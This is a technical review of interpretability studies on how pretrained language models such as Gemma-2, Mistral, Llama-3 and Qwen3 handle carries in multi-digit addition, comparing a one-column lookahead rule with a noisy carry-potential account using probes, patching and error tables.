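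Pretrained models offer few of these advantages. Their training text is enormous and often secret, their tokens may hold several digits, and the components they use for arithmetic may also serve other functions. Bie and colleagues found many misaligned and runaway answers in commercial models, but the small models' rigid format makes misalignment unlikely, because digits always occupy the same places, and runaway answers impossible, because answers have a fixed length. Success at the length used in training also doesn't show that a model can add longer numbers.

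Both kinds of model have trouble with long carry cascades, but the one-layer circuit covers two columns to the right, while pretrained models, according to Baeumel and colleagues, look ahead only one. The one-layer circuit should therefore get 147 + 255 right every time, unlike the one-column lookahead rule. Someone who used the one-layer circuit to predict a pretrained model's errors would correctly expect trouble around column sums of 9 but would mark many of the hard problems as easy.

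The difference is greater for subtraction. *Can LLMs Subtract Numbers?* (2025) tested eight pretrained models and found that their errors were concentrated in problems where the second number is larger than the first. The models often gave the right digits but left out the minus sign, even though probes could detect from their internal activity that the answer should be negative. The paper reports that Qwen3-8B got almost 100% of additions right but only about 57% of subtractions.

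An early version of the small models also did worse on problems with negative answers, so the researchers added more of these problems to the training data. A faulty borrow circuit would produce wrong digits, mostly in problems where a borrow has to pass through columns of equal digits, but it wouldn't explain why a model gets every digit right and omits the sign.

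## One-digit lookahead in pretrained models and cascading carries

Nobody has mapped how pretrained models carry as completely as researchers have for small transformers. Baeumel and colleagues took a different approach. They proposed the lookahead rule, then checked it against the answers of Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

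### The rule and its formula

Under the lookahead rule, a model decides each carry from the raw sum, t, of the next column alone. The carry coming into that column could be anything from 0 to some maximum, c_max, so there are two candidates for the carry going out:

c = ⌊t / 10⌋ or c = ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋

When adding k numbers, the largest possible carry, c_max, is ⌊9k / 10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. If the candidate carries agree, the model uses that value; otherwise it picks one of them at random, with equal chances.

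For 147 + 293, t is 13. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the carry is certain. For 147 + 255, t is 9. 9/10 rounds down to 0 but 10/10 is 1, which produces the coin flip between 3 and 4 described earlier. Coin flips are more common when adding more numbers. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add to 28, so the carry is ⌊28/10⌋ = 2 or ⌊31/10⌋ = 3, and the model's answer starts with 8 or 9.

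Baeumel and colleagues' verbal description of the rule doesn't quite match the formula. In their introduction, a model adding 147 and 255 wrongly predicts no carry from 4 + 5 = 9 and writes 3 in the hundreds place. A model that always did this would get every cascading carry wrong but would never make a mistake when a column of 9 receives no carry. A model following the formula would be wrong half the time in both cases, and the models' actual answers fit neither version.

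### What the probes found

Baeumel and colleagues got the idea for the rule from probes. At every layer, they trained probes to predict each digit of a three-digit sum from the model's activity just before it wrote the first digit, using 4,500 sums for training and 500 for testing. In Mistral and Gemma-2-9B, which write one digit at a time, the probes predicted the first digit accurately and the tens digit less well. Accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama-3, the probes could predict all three digits, as expected of a model that has to write all three at once.

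In the February 2025 version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues also compared the probes' accuracy on different kinds of carry. The probes were less accurate on the first two digits when the tens column added up to 9.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Mistral and Gemma-2 disregard the units column when they write the first digit. Their conclusion relies on probes failing to find the answer's units digit, but the units column affects the first digit only through its carry. A model's activity could indicate that 7 + 5 reaches ten without indicating that the result ends in 2, and a probe trained to find the 2 could miss the carry.

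### Five kinds of carry

The main test uses five sets of 100 sums, DS1 to DS5, which together cover every way a carry can affect the first digit of a three-digit answer. The table shows how often each model got that digit right when the prompt contained only the sum.

| Dataset | Example | Carry into the first digit under the rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
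| DS1: no carry, tens don't add to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| DS2: units carry, but the carry stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 0 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| DS3: units carry, and the carry passes through a 9 | 246 + 155 = 401 | coin flip | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| DS4: tens carry directly | 252 + 163 = 415 | 1 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DS5: no carry, but the tens add to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | coin flip | 71% | 75% | 80% |

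Llama-3-8B got at least 99% on every set, so these sums reveal nothing about its lookahead.

These results are the best evidence for the rule. All three models were nearly perfect on DS1, DS2 and DS4 and clearly worse on DS3 and DS5. The mistakes also began where the rule predicts. In every set, Gemma-2-9B got the first digit right exactly as often as the whole answer, so every wrong answer had a wrong first digit.

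The results also help answer whether close carries cause errors when the raw sum is 8 or 10, which Bie and colleagues' counts left open. If the sums within each set were otherwise random, the tens digits added to 8 in about a fifth of DS2, where the carry from the units brought the total to 9, and to exactly 10 in about a fifth of DS4. Mistral got every first digit right in both sets, so its difficulty seems specific to raw sums of 9. The result for Gemma-2-2B is less clear, since its four mistakes on DS2 could have come from raw sums of 8.

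The rule treats the carry as a coin flip on DS3 and DS5 and so predicts 50% accuracy, but the models scored between 68% and 94%. Baeumel and colleagues noted that Gemma-2-9B did better than expected on DS3 and suggested that it tends to carry when the lookahead is ambiguous. But that tendency should make it do badly on DS5, where carrying is wrong, and it scored 80% there.

The two scores together show that the strict rule can't be right. A model that uses only the tens column can't distinguish DS3 from DS5, because the tens digits add to 9 in both. If it carries in a fraction q of these cases, it will be right with probability q on DS3 and 1 − q on DS5, so the two scores should add up to about 100%, whatever q is. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. With 100 sums in each set, chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large. Baeumel and colleagues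 don't make this calculation, but it follows from their table. The models almost certainly use some information from the units column, though not reliably enough to get all these sums right.

A weaker version of the rule still holds. The models handle the next column well and the one after it poorly. This still predicts which sums will be hard for them, but no longer how often they'll fail.

### Checking the predicted ceilings

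Baeumel and colleagues call the rule an upper bound on accuracy. For two numbers, their bound for the first digit is 97.4%, which matches the 2.6% error rate mentioned earlier. For four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible column sums leave the carry undecided, so the bound is (28 + 4.5)/37 = 87.8%.

These figures treat all column sums as equally likely, which they aren't. The calculations below correct this and don't appear in the paper.

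When the digits are random, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. With two numbers, the carry is undecided only if that last digit is 9, which happens 10% of the time. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as high as 3, so a last digit of 7, 8 or 9 leaves it undecided, which happens 30% of the time. A model that flips a coin in these cases gets:

- two numbers: 1 − 0.10/2 = 95%
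- four numbers: 1 − 0.30/2 = 85%

A model that looks only one column ahead could do better than guessing at random by always choosing the more likely carry. Two random units digits produce a carry 45% of the time, so when the tens digits add to 9, the better guess is no carry. That guess is right 55% of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 95.5%.

With four numbers, good guessing helps much more. The units column produces a carry of 0 in 7.15% of cases, 1 in 52.8%, 2 in 37.95% and 3 in 2.1%. The best guess depends on the last digit of the tens column's raw sum:

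- If it is 7, only a carry of 3 would take the column past the next ten. Guessing that this won't happen is right 97.9% of the time.
- If it is 8, a carry of 2 or 3 is needed. Guessing that it won't happen is right 59.95% of the time.
- If it is 9, any carry is enough. Guessing that it will happen is right 92.85% of the time.

The overall accuracy is 0.70 + 0.10 × (0.979 + 0.5995 + 0.9285) = 95.1%, almost the same as for two numbers. This assumes that only one column lies beyond the lookahead. But four three-digit numbers usually have a four-digit sum, which puts two columns beyond the lookahead and lowers the accuracy to about 94.3%.

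| Numbers added | Ceiling in the paper | Undecided carries, random digits | Accuracy with a coin flip | Accuracy with the likelier carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 10% | 95% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 20% | 90% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 30% | 85% | 95.1% |
| 11 | 54.0% | 90% | 55% | about 92% |

(For eleven numbers, the paper's own formula gives 55%, so the printed 54.0% looks like a slip. The 92% is a normal approximation.)

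The table's last column gives the ceiling for a model that uses only the next digit column, whatever its method of guessing. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8% of first digits right when adding two numbers, and 99.2% when the prompt included a solved example. Both scores are above every ceiling in the table. Without and with the example, Mistral scored 94.0% and 96.2%, and Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2% and 94.6%.

In the February version, Baeumel and colleagues already called the rule an upper bound, but they also wrote that 97.4% corresponded "almost exactly" to the accuracy of Mistral and an older model, Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B scored 97.12% without an example and 98.04% with one, and the second score was already slightly above the bound.

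The rule doesn't limit Gemma-2-9B's accuracy, but it does seem to predict where the model's errors occur. DS1 to DS5 would make up about 24.75%, 20.25%, 4.5%, 45% and 5.5% of random sums. Weighting Gemma-2-9B's scores by these shares gives an expected accuracy of 98.4%, close to the 98.8% it achieved. Nearly seven-eighths of the expected errors come from the 10% of sums in which the tens digits add to 9.

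The same calculation is less accurate for the other two models. It gives 97.4% for Mistral and 95.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but they scored 94.0% and 92.2%. Each model got about three more first digits wrong per hundred sums than the five datasets suggest. Baeumel and colleagues don't say what these extra errors were, and the rule doesn't predict them.

### Adding up to eleven numbers

Baeumel and colleagues also tested the models on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each sum length. Accuracy fell steeply as the sums got longer. They report that without a solved example in the prompt, first-digit accuracy stayed just below the paper's ceilings, then dropped further below them for sums of about eight numbers or more. They suspect that models rarely encounter such long sums in training.

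In the February version, Mistral, given no example, got the first digit right 87.8% of the time with three numbers (the paper's ceiling is 92.8%), 79.2% with four (ceiling 87.8%) and 64.3% with six (ceiling 77.3%). Gemma-7B did better with an example, getting about 96% for three numbers and 91% for four, again above the ceilings.

I don't think this adds much support for the rule.

Almost any account would predict a decline in accuracy, since longer prompts have more digits to read and more places to make a mistake. A short lookahead doesn't require the decline to be steep. A model that looked one column ahead and chose the likelier carry would stay above 90% accuracy for sums of up to eleven numbers. The steeply falling ceilings come from assuming that the model chooses between possible carries at random, and the models' scores on DS3 and DS5 were already evidence against that assumption.

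### Six-digit sums in Llama-3

Llama-3's difficult carries are the ones that cross from one token to the next, so Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, where the carry from the hundreds into the thousands does this. There were three more datasets of 100 sums each:

- DS6 has no carries, as in 111234 + 111514 = 222748.
- DS7 has a direct carry from the hundreds, as in 111721 + 111435 = 223156.
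- DS8 has a carry that starts in the tens and passes through a 9 in the hundreds, as in 111382 + 111634 = 223016.

The rule predicts low accuracy on the thousands digit only in DS8. Baeumel and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on that digit drops sharply in DS8. Llama-3-70B, a much larger model of the same family, had the same weakness. Its accuracy on the thousands digit was 79% in DS6, 67% in DS7 and 48% in DS8, where it was far lower than on any of the other five digits.

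The other figures fit the rule less well. The 12-point drop from DS6 to DS7 shouldn't happen under the rule, because a direct carry is within the lookahead, though with 100 sums per set the drop could be partly chance. Llama-3-70B also got the first digit wrong in 30% of the sums that had no carries, and a short lookahead can't explain those errors.

The six-digit test also lacks a counterpart to DS5, in which the hundreds digits add to 9 and no carry arrives, so its results can't distinguish a model that guesses when a column adds to 9 from one that leaves out the carry.

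### Separate circuits for separate digits

To find out what produces the lookahead inside a model, Baeumel and colleagues drew on an earlier study of how models compute each digit. In that study, *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to the digits in one column. They gave each neuron a Fisher score, which is high if the neuron's activity differs between sums with different digits in that column, such as 7 + 1 and 2 + 4 in the units column, but stays similar across sums with the same digits there. The neurons that scored above a threshold for a column formed that column's circuit.

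The experimenters then tested the circuits by patching. Llama-3-8B normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. Replacing the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773 should change only the last digit, giving 573. Across 200 pairs of additions, patching gave exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for the units circuit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

The circuits are therefore real to some degree, but they are large and imprecise. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama-3-8B belonged to one of them. Patching the units circuit lowered the probability of the original answer by about 79 percentage points. Only 31 of those points went to the intended answer, and about 30 went to answers that didn't combine the digits of the two sums. These are best-case figures, because the experimenters chose the threshold that worked best for each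 circuit.

Gemma-2-9B is arranged differently because it writes one digit at a time. When it is about to write the hundreds digit, it has a very large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that is substantial only in layers 28 to 31, and no units circuit. These circuits seem to implement the lookahead rule. The model is not writing the tens digit at that point, so the tens circuit most likely determines the carry.

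### Patching the tens circuit

Baeumel and colleagues tested this on 200 pairs of sums. They ran Gemma-2-9B on a sum without carries, such as 347 + 231 = 578, and patched in the tens circuit's activity from a sum whose tens column carries, such as 347 + 482 = 829. If the circuit conveys the carry, the first digit should change from 5 to 6. The probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

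The result is large, and it is also specific because almost all the lost probability went to the digit that an extra carry would produce. If the patch had simply copied the other sum's first digit, the answer would have started with 8.

In Llama-3-8B, Baeumel and colleagues had found that the same kind of patch usually changed the tens digit without passing on a carry, so 578 became 528 more often than 628. They concluded that the model probably handles carries outside the digit circuits. So far, the evidence for a tens circuit that conveys carries comes from one model, although the lookahead rule is supposed to apply to all of them.

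The patch identifies a route for direct carries, but it doesn't show that the model looks ahead only one digit. Any method that adds correctly has to let a carry from the tens change the hundreds digit, so a model that handled cascading carries would pass this test too.

The evidence for an end point, the missing units circuit, is weak because the search for circuits used only sums without carries. The search would have missed a neuron that becomes active only when the units column reaches ten. The scores on DS3 and DS5 suggest that something in Gemma-2-9B does convey whether that column reaches ten.

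A more decisive experiment would start from 147 + 252 = 399 and patch in activity from 147 + 255 = 402. The tens digits are the same in both, so under the strict rule the units could not change the first digit from 3 to 4. If patching some set of neurons changed it, but only when the tens digits add to 9, researchers would have found the second step of the lookahead. Baeumel and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

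### Replies and newer tests

Nobody seems to have challenged the ceilings in print or repeated DS1 to DS5 on a model from 2026. Later work mostly cites the rule but studies something slightly different. Bie and colleagues credit it as an explanation of close carry errors, but their tests of frontier models use much longer numbers and don't isolate columns with a raw sum of 9. *The Shape of Addition* describes the lookahead as a bottleneck, but proposes that models keep a noisy running estimate of the carry instead of choosing between whole-number carries.

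The most direct challenge to a fixed lookahead is *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control carrying, with different heads handling carries of different lengths. The paper attributes failures on long sums to the heads' lack of a global view of the numbers. If pretrained models like Gemma-2-9B have such heads, the number of columns they can look ahead would depend on which heads they learned and how well those heads work. That would fit a model that nearly always gets direct carries right and gets most, but not all, of the longer ones.

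## A noisy running estimate of the carry

If Mistral and Gemma-2 do use some information from the units column, it may take the form suggested in *The Shape of Addition* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). According to the paper, the model's running estimate is a decimal number that covers everything to the right of the digit it is writing, and the model rounds this number down to get the carry.

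Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit. The researchers gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so none of the mistakes they studied was caused by an earlier one.

### The carry potential

The quantity the model is supposed to estimate is the carry potential, written Φ. It is the value of all the columns to the right, expressed as a decimal:

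Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. For the first digit of 147 + 255, the tens add to 9 and the units to 12, so Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. The whole part, 1, is the true carry. An easier way to get the same number is to remove each operand's first digit, add what remains (47 + 55 = 102), and divide by 100.

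Rounding Φ down always gives the right carry, so a model with an exact value of Φ would never miss one, however long the cascade. But long cascades leave very little room for error in the estimate of Φ. In 44447 + 55555 = 100002, the carry potential for the leading digit is 1.00002. If the 7 were a 2, the potential would be 0.99997 and there would be no carry.

### From noise to an error curve

*The Shape of Addition* assumes that the model's estimate is Φ plus a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. This noise is inaccuracy that varies from one sum to another. It does not come from randomness in how the model picks its answer, because the model always chose its most probable token and would give the same answer if asked the same sum again.

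If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance that the estimate drops below the whole number and the model leaves out a carry. The second is the chance that it reaches the next whole number and the model carries one too many.

For 147 + 255, δ is 0.02. If σ is 0.05, the model loses the carry when the estimate is more than 0.4 standard deviations too low, which has probability Q(0.4), or about 34%. The second term is practically zero, because the estimate would have to be almost 20 standard deviations too high.

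Plotted against Φ, the error rate is high near every whole number and almost zero in between. The researchers call this shape a bathtub.

### How well the curve fits

The measured error rates for Qwen3-4B had this shape, with peaks near 1 and 2. The best-fitting noise level was about 0.05, with an R² of 0.80. The researchers counted only answers whose first wrong digit was off by one and left out ranges of Φ with few examples. They also fitted the formula to Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit sums, where the noise level was again about 0.05, and to Gemma-3-4B on ten-digit sums, where it was about 0.07. Both of these fits had an R² of about 0.7.

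The formula predicts the position and height of the peaks. Nothing in it can move them away from the whole numbers, and their height is fixed because an estimate centred exactly on a whole number falls below it half the time, whatever the noise level σ is. The width of the peaks isn't a prediction, because σ is fitted to the same errors that it explains. Predicting the whole curve would require measuring the noise from the model's internal activity before predicting the errors, which the paper doesn't do. Researchers could, for example, train a probe to read Φ and measure how widely its readings scatter around the true value.

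The lookahead rule also produces a bathtub-shaped curve, as the noise account does. Baeumel and colleagues list the cases where, with three numbers, the rule leaves the carry undecided: when the next column's raw sum is 8, 9, 18 or 19. These sums put Φ near 1 or 2. The table compares the two accounts on sums of three long numbers with random digits. The figures for the lookahead rule are averages over the values just above and just below the whole number, and they don't appear in either paper.

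| Distance of Φ from 1 or 2 | Errors with noise of 0.05 | Errors under the lookahead rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 26% |
| 0.15 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% |

Both accounts predict peaks of the same height in the same places, but the lookahead rule predicts much wider ones. A fitted noise level of 0.05 implies narrow peaks, which favours the noise account. Comparing fits of both curves would have been more informative, but the researchers tested only the noise formula.

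The fitted noise is also too small to explain how often Qwen3-4B made errors. If δ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the formula's average error rate is σ√(2/π), or about 4% per digit when σ is 0.05. A sum of three ten-digit numbers involves ten carries, so the model should get about 0.96¹⁰ = 66% of the sums right. But it got 28.1% right on the 1,000 sums that the researchers set aside to test a correction method.

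Qwen3-8B is much closer to the formula. It got 56.3% of its twelve-digit sums right, and noise of 0.05 implies about 61%. So the fit assigns the same noise level to two models even though one fails far more often. The lookahead rule implies that about 10% of digits are wrong. That gives roughly 35% of ten-digit sums right, which is not far from Qwen3-4B's score, but only 28% of twelve-digit sums, which is half of Qwen3-8B's score.

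### What happens at zero

The formula gives absurd results when the carry potential is 0. In 300 + 200, the columns to the right of the hundreds contain only zeros, so no carry is possible. But δ is 0, so the formula gives a 50% chance of wrongly carrying −1, which would make the answer start with 4. The units digit of every sum also has a potential of 0, since there is nothing to its right, so the formula implies that models get half of all units digits wrong.

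Similarly, at the other end of the range, Φ is 1.98 for the first digit of 199 + 199. The formula gives a 34% chance that the model carries 2, even though adding two numbers can never produce a carry of 2.

The natural fix is to allow only possible carries, so that any estimate below 0 counts as 0. *The Shape of Addition* doesn't mention such a limit, though it reports that the first and last digits of the answer don't follow the usual curve. In the middle of a long sum of three numbers, the problem hardly matters, because Φ is below 0.1 in only about one column in 6,000. But the main fit pools all positions in the answer, and the paper doesn't explain how it treats the units digit.

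### More numbers, more noise

The fitted noise level rose with more numbers to add, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the safe regions between whole numbers largely disappear. Even when Φ is exactly halfway between two whole numbers, the formula gives an error rate of 4.6%, and the average over all values of Φ is about 20%.

They suggest that the noise grows because attention has to gather information from more numbers, and that longer numbers also increase it. They didn't test either cause separately. Each of the three noise levels was fitted on its own, and the noise account provides no way to work out σ for a given task, so it can't be used to predict how quickly accuracy falls as numbers are added.

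### Evidence from the last layer

The idea of a continuous estimate came from looking at Qwen3-4B's internal activity. Just before the model writes a digit, its last layer holds a list of 2,560 numbers. The researchers plotted each list as a point in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar lists close together. They looked mainly at the fifth digit of each answer.

The points formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Within each cluster, they separated by the true carry, so a 3 from 3 + 0 was in a different place from a 3 from 2 + 1. Points with the same last digit in their raw sum formed a thread through neighbouring clusters. For example, the thread for raw sums ending in 1 ran from the cluster for 1 (no carry) to those for 2 (a carry of 1) and 3 (a carry of 2). Position along a thread followed Φ fairly smoothly, and most wrong answers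 lay in the gaps between clusters.

Maps like this can create patterns that aren't in the data. Another mapping method, t-SNE, gave a similar picture, but a simpler method that plots only the two directions of greatest variation showed the clusters without the threads. Distances computed from all 2,560 numbers also varied with Φ, which is a better check than comparing maps.

The exceptions were threads for raw sums ending in 8 or 9, where a carry can change the digit from 9 to 0. The clusters for 9 and 0 are far apart, and the researchers argue that this makes it hard for the model to confuse them. If they are right, mistakes that turn a 9 into a 0, or the reverse, should be rarer than the rest, and the formula needs to be amended because it gives the same chance of a wrong carry for every digit. The paper doesn't break down error rates by digit, so we can't tell from it whether these mistakes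 are rarer.

Probes could read a lot from the same activity. At the fifth digit, on sets of examples balanced separately for each quantity, they identified:

- the digit the model was about to write, with 98.8% accuracy
- the last digit of the raw sum, with 98.6%
- the true carry, with 96.8%
- the correct digit, with 94.9%
- the carry potential, rounded down, with 92.1%.

The whole-number carry was therefore easier to read than the decimal quantity from which the model supposedly derives it. This is only a weak objection, since the model should already have rounded by the last layer. But these accuracies give no particular reason to prefer a continuous estimate to a discrete one.

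In a separate analysis of all 36 layers, probes learned almost nothing about the current digit before layer 24, where the raw sum and the carry potential both became readable. Carry information rose most sharply in the output of the attention heads, which suggests that attention gathers the carry and the MLPs refine it later. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't located the circuit that does this.

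### Pushing the carry by hand

To test whether position along a thread affects the answer, the researchers took columns with a raw sum ending in 3. A carry of 1 makes the answer digit 4, and a carry of 2 makes it 5. They calculated the average activity for correct 4s and for correct 5s, then shifted the activity in each example along the line between the two averages.

They describe four examples. The model switched from a correct 4, with a carry potential of 1.62, to a 5 after a push of about 0.5, and from a correct 5, with a potential of 2.36, to a 4 after about the same push in the other direction. Two wrong answers changed after smaller pushes. A 5 that should have been a 4, with a potential of 1.96, changed after a push of 0.1, and a 4 that should have been a 5, with a potential of 2.00, changed after a push of 0.3.

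The noise account predicts this result, but almost any other account would too. In the last layer, the line runs from activity that makes the model write 4 to activity that makes it write 5, so moving along it should favour 5 however the model computes its carries. And if a model scored the wrong digit only slightly above the right one, a small push should change its answer. The same kind of push in layer 24, before the model has selected a digit, would be a stronger test.

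### Repairing wrong digits

The researchers also used the idea to correct the model's digits during generation. One probe reads the last digit of the column's raw sum, and another reads the carry potential. If the model's digit doesn't fit the two readings, the method replaces it with the raw sum plus the potential rounded down.

The second probe's reading is imprecise, so the method allows a tolerance. Suppose the model starts its answer to 147 + 255 with 3. The hundreds digits add to 3, so this is right only if there is no carry. If the probe reads the potential as 1.15 and the tolerance is 0.1, the true value could be anything from 1.05 to 1.25. Every value in that range means a carry of 1, so the method changes the 3 to a 4. But if the probe reads 1.05, the range is 0.95 to 1.15, which includes values below 1. A carry of 0 is therefore possible, and the method leaves the wrong digit unchanged.

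With a tolerance of 0.1, the share of correct digits rose from 86.26% to 89.56%. The method fixed 30.5% of the wrong digits and left 98.1% of the correct ones unchanged. With no tolerance, it fixed 44.4% of the wrong digits but made so many correct ones wrong that overall accuracy reached only 87.27%.

The researchers present this as evidence that the correct information is still inside the model when it writes a wrong digit. That seems fair, but the result is weaker evidence that the information takes the form of a noisy carry potential. Replacing the model's digit with the output of a probe trained to read the correct digit raised accuracy nearly as much, to 89.13%. For Qwen3-8B, this simpler method did better, reaching 95.47% against 94.62%.

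The method wasn't especially good at fixing carry mistakes either. At the fifth digit, 657 of the model's 705 errors were off by one, and the method fixed 96 of these, or 15%. It fixed 12 of the other 48 errors, or 25%. The second group is small, so the difference may be due to chance. But the tolerance would tend to have this effect, because it protects doubtful digits near a whole number, where the mistakes should occur if the noise account is right.

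### Is the carry at fault, or the column sum?

A wrong digit could come from a wrong carry or from a mistake in adding the column. To separate the two, the researchers ran the correction method with no tolerance and replaced one probe's output at a time with the true value.

| Raw sum | Carry | Correct digits overall | Wrong digits fixed | Correct digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probe | probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
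| probe | true value | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| true value | probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Supplying the true carry helped more than supplying the true raw sum. *The Shape of Addition* concludes that a noisy carry is the main cause of the errors and that the model's column sums are robust.

The overall figures support this, but the column for wrong digits doesn't. When the method has the true carry, it can fix a wrong digit only if the raw-sum probe is right, so that probe was right for about 69% of the wrong digits. By the same reasoning, the carry probe was right for nearly as many, about 65%. Most of the carry probe's disadvantage comes from digits the model had already got right, where the carry probe was mistaken 5.4% of the time and the raw-sum probe 1.0%.

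The probes read the last layer, where the digit the model has chosen dominates, so a wrong digit could make the raw-sum probe give a wrong sum even if the model added the column correctly. The probe results therefore don't show that bad column sums cause half the errors. The fact that 93% of the errors at the fifth digit were off by one is better evidence that the carry is at fault, because a wrong carry nearly always changes the digit by one, while a badly added column could be wrong by any amount.

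### Four sums that separate the two accounts

The lookahead rule and the noise account both predict that carries are hard near a column sum of 9, but they differ on which sums are hard. The comparison below applies each formula to the first digit of four sums, using an illustrative noise level of 0.05. It does not appear in either paper.

| Sum | Raw sum of the tens | Total sum of the tens | Carry potential | Errors with noise of 0.05 | Errors under the lookahead rule |
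|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 10 | 1.02 | 34% | 50% |
| 151 + 240 = 391 | 9 | 9 | 0.91 | 4% | 50% |
| 151 + 250 = 401 | 10 | 10 | 1.01 | 42% | 0% |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8 | 9 | 0.98 | 34% | 0% |

Both accounts predict frequent errors on 147 + 255. Only the lookahead rule predicts them on 151 + 240, because the units digits are so small that the potential stays well below 1.

The lookahead rule predicts no errors on the last two sums. In 151 + 250, the tens add to 10, so they must produce a carry. In 149 + 249, they add to 8, so they can't produce one even with a carry from the units. But on the noise account, these sums are about as hard as 147 + 255, because both potentials are within 0.02 of a whole number.

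All four sums have a tens column that totals 9 or 10, so Bie and colleagues would count a wrong first digit in any of them as a close carry error. With two numbers, the next column totals 9 exactly when Φ is between 0.9 and 1, and 10 exactly when Φ is between 1 and 1.1, so a carry is close when Φ is within 0.1 of 1. All errors under the lookahead rule fall in that range, and so do nearly all errors under the noise account with σ at 0.05, so a high share of close carry errors supports both accounts equally.

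The finding that models fail at close carries independently, with a fixed probability p, doesn't distinguish them either. On the noise account, the chance of failure depends on the lower digits and ranges from about 2% to 50% across close carries. But the lower digits at one close carry are usually only weakly related to those at the next, so over many problems the failures would look much like independent failures at an average rate. For a small noise level σ, that rate is about 4σ, so a p of 2% would correspond to a σ of only 0.005.

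### What the existing data suggest

Baeumel and colleagues' five datasets provide a partial test because they group sums by the raw sum of the tens digits and by whether the units carry. The table gives the share of answers with a wrong first digit. The noise column assumes random digits and σ = 0.05. The Gemma-7B figures come from the February 2025 version of their paper.

| Dataset | Lookahead rule | Noise of 0.05 | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
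|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS2: units carry, tens add to 8 or less | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| DS3: units carry, tens add to 9 | 50% | 32% | 23% | 19% | 32% | 6% |
| DS4: tens add to 10 or more | 0% | 2–3% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| DS5: no carry, tens add to 9 | 50% | 24% | 29% | 14% | 25% | 20% |

Gemma-2-2B's results are very close to what the noise account predicts, even though the noise level comes from a different model doing a different task. For Gemma-7B, a noise level of about 0.025 would give 22% on DS3 and 12% on DS5, which is also close to the model's results.

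Mistral's results are harder to explain with a noisy running estimate. Its error rates on DS3 and DS5 suggest a noise level of about 0.05, and at that level it should have made about four mistakes on DS2 and DS4 together. It made none, which would happen by chance only 1% to 3% of the time. The lookahead rule fits this result better.

The noise formula doesn't fit Gemma-2-9B's errors at any noise level. On average, the sums in DS3 are closer to a whole number than those in DS5, so the formula always predicts more errors on DS3, but Gemma-2-9B made 6 errors on DS3 and 20 on DS5. Noise could still explain these results if the model's estimate were also consistently a little high. An estimate 0.013 too high, with noise of 0.015, would give error rates of about 5% on DS3 and 18% on DS5. But this adds a second fitted quantity, and two fitted quantities can easily match two error rates.

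One published mistake breaks the lookahead rule. The sample problem in *The Shape of Addition* adds three twelve-digit numbers, 651507672825, 369229089834 and 294552136401. The correct answer starts 1315288, but the model wrote 1315289, adding a carry that wasn't there. The raw sum of the next column is 7, and the carry into it can be at most 2, so its total can't reach 10 and looking one column ahead would have ruled out a carry. The carry potential is 0.899, and with noise of 0.05 the formula gives this mistake a 2% chance. It also wouldn't count as a close carry error, because the next column totals 8 with its incoming carry. We can't tell from one example how common such mistakes are, but a count of them would be good evidence against the lookahead rule.

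A cleaner test would keep the tens digits adding to 9 and vary only the units, with many sums for each units total from 0 to 18. Under the lookahead rule, the error rate should stay at 50% for every units total. Under a noisy estimate with noise of 0.05, it should climb from 2% when the units add to 0 to 42% when they add to 9, peak at 50% when they add to 10, then fall to 5% at 18. A flat error rate well below 50% would count against both accounts and would suggest that the model checks the second column with a separate step that sometimes fails.

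## Answers assembled from many partial heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that Llama3-8B does arithmetic by combining many rough rules, or heuristics, each of which only narrows down the answer. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 follows one such rule. The researchers found no digit-by-digit procedure of the kind that accounts of carrying assume. Llama3-8B writes a small answer as one token, so it never has to pass a carry between tokens on problems with small answers.

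### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit by activation patching, using 100 solved problems for each of the four basic operations. They scored each component's effect as:

E = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

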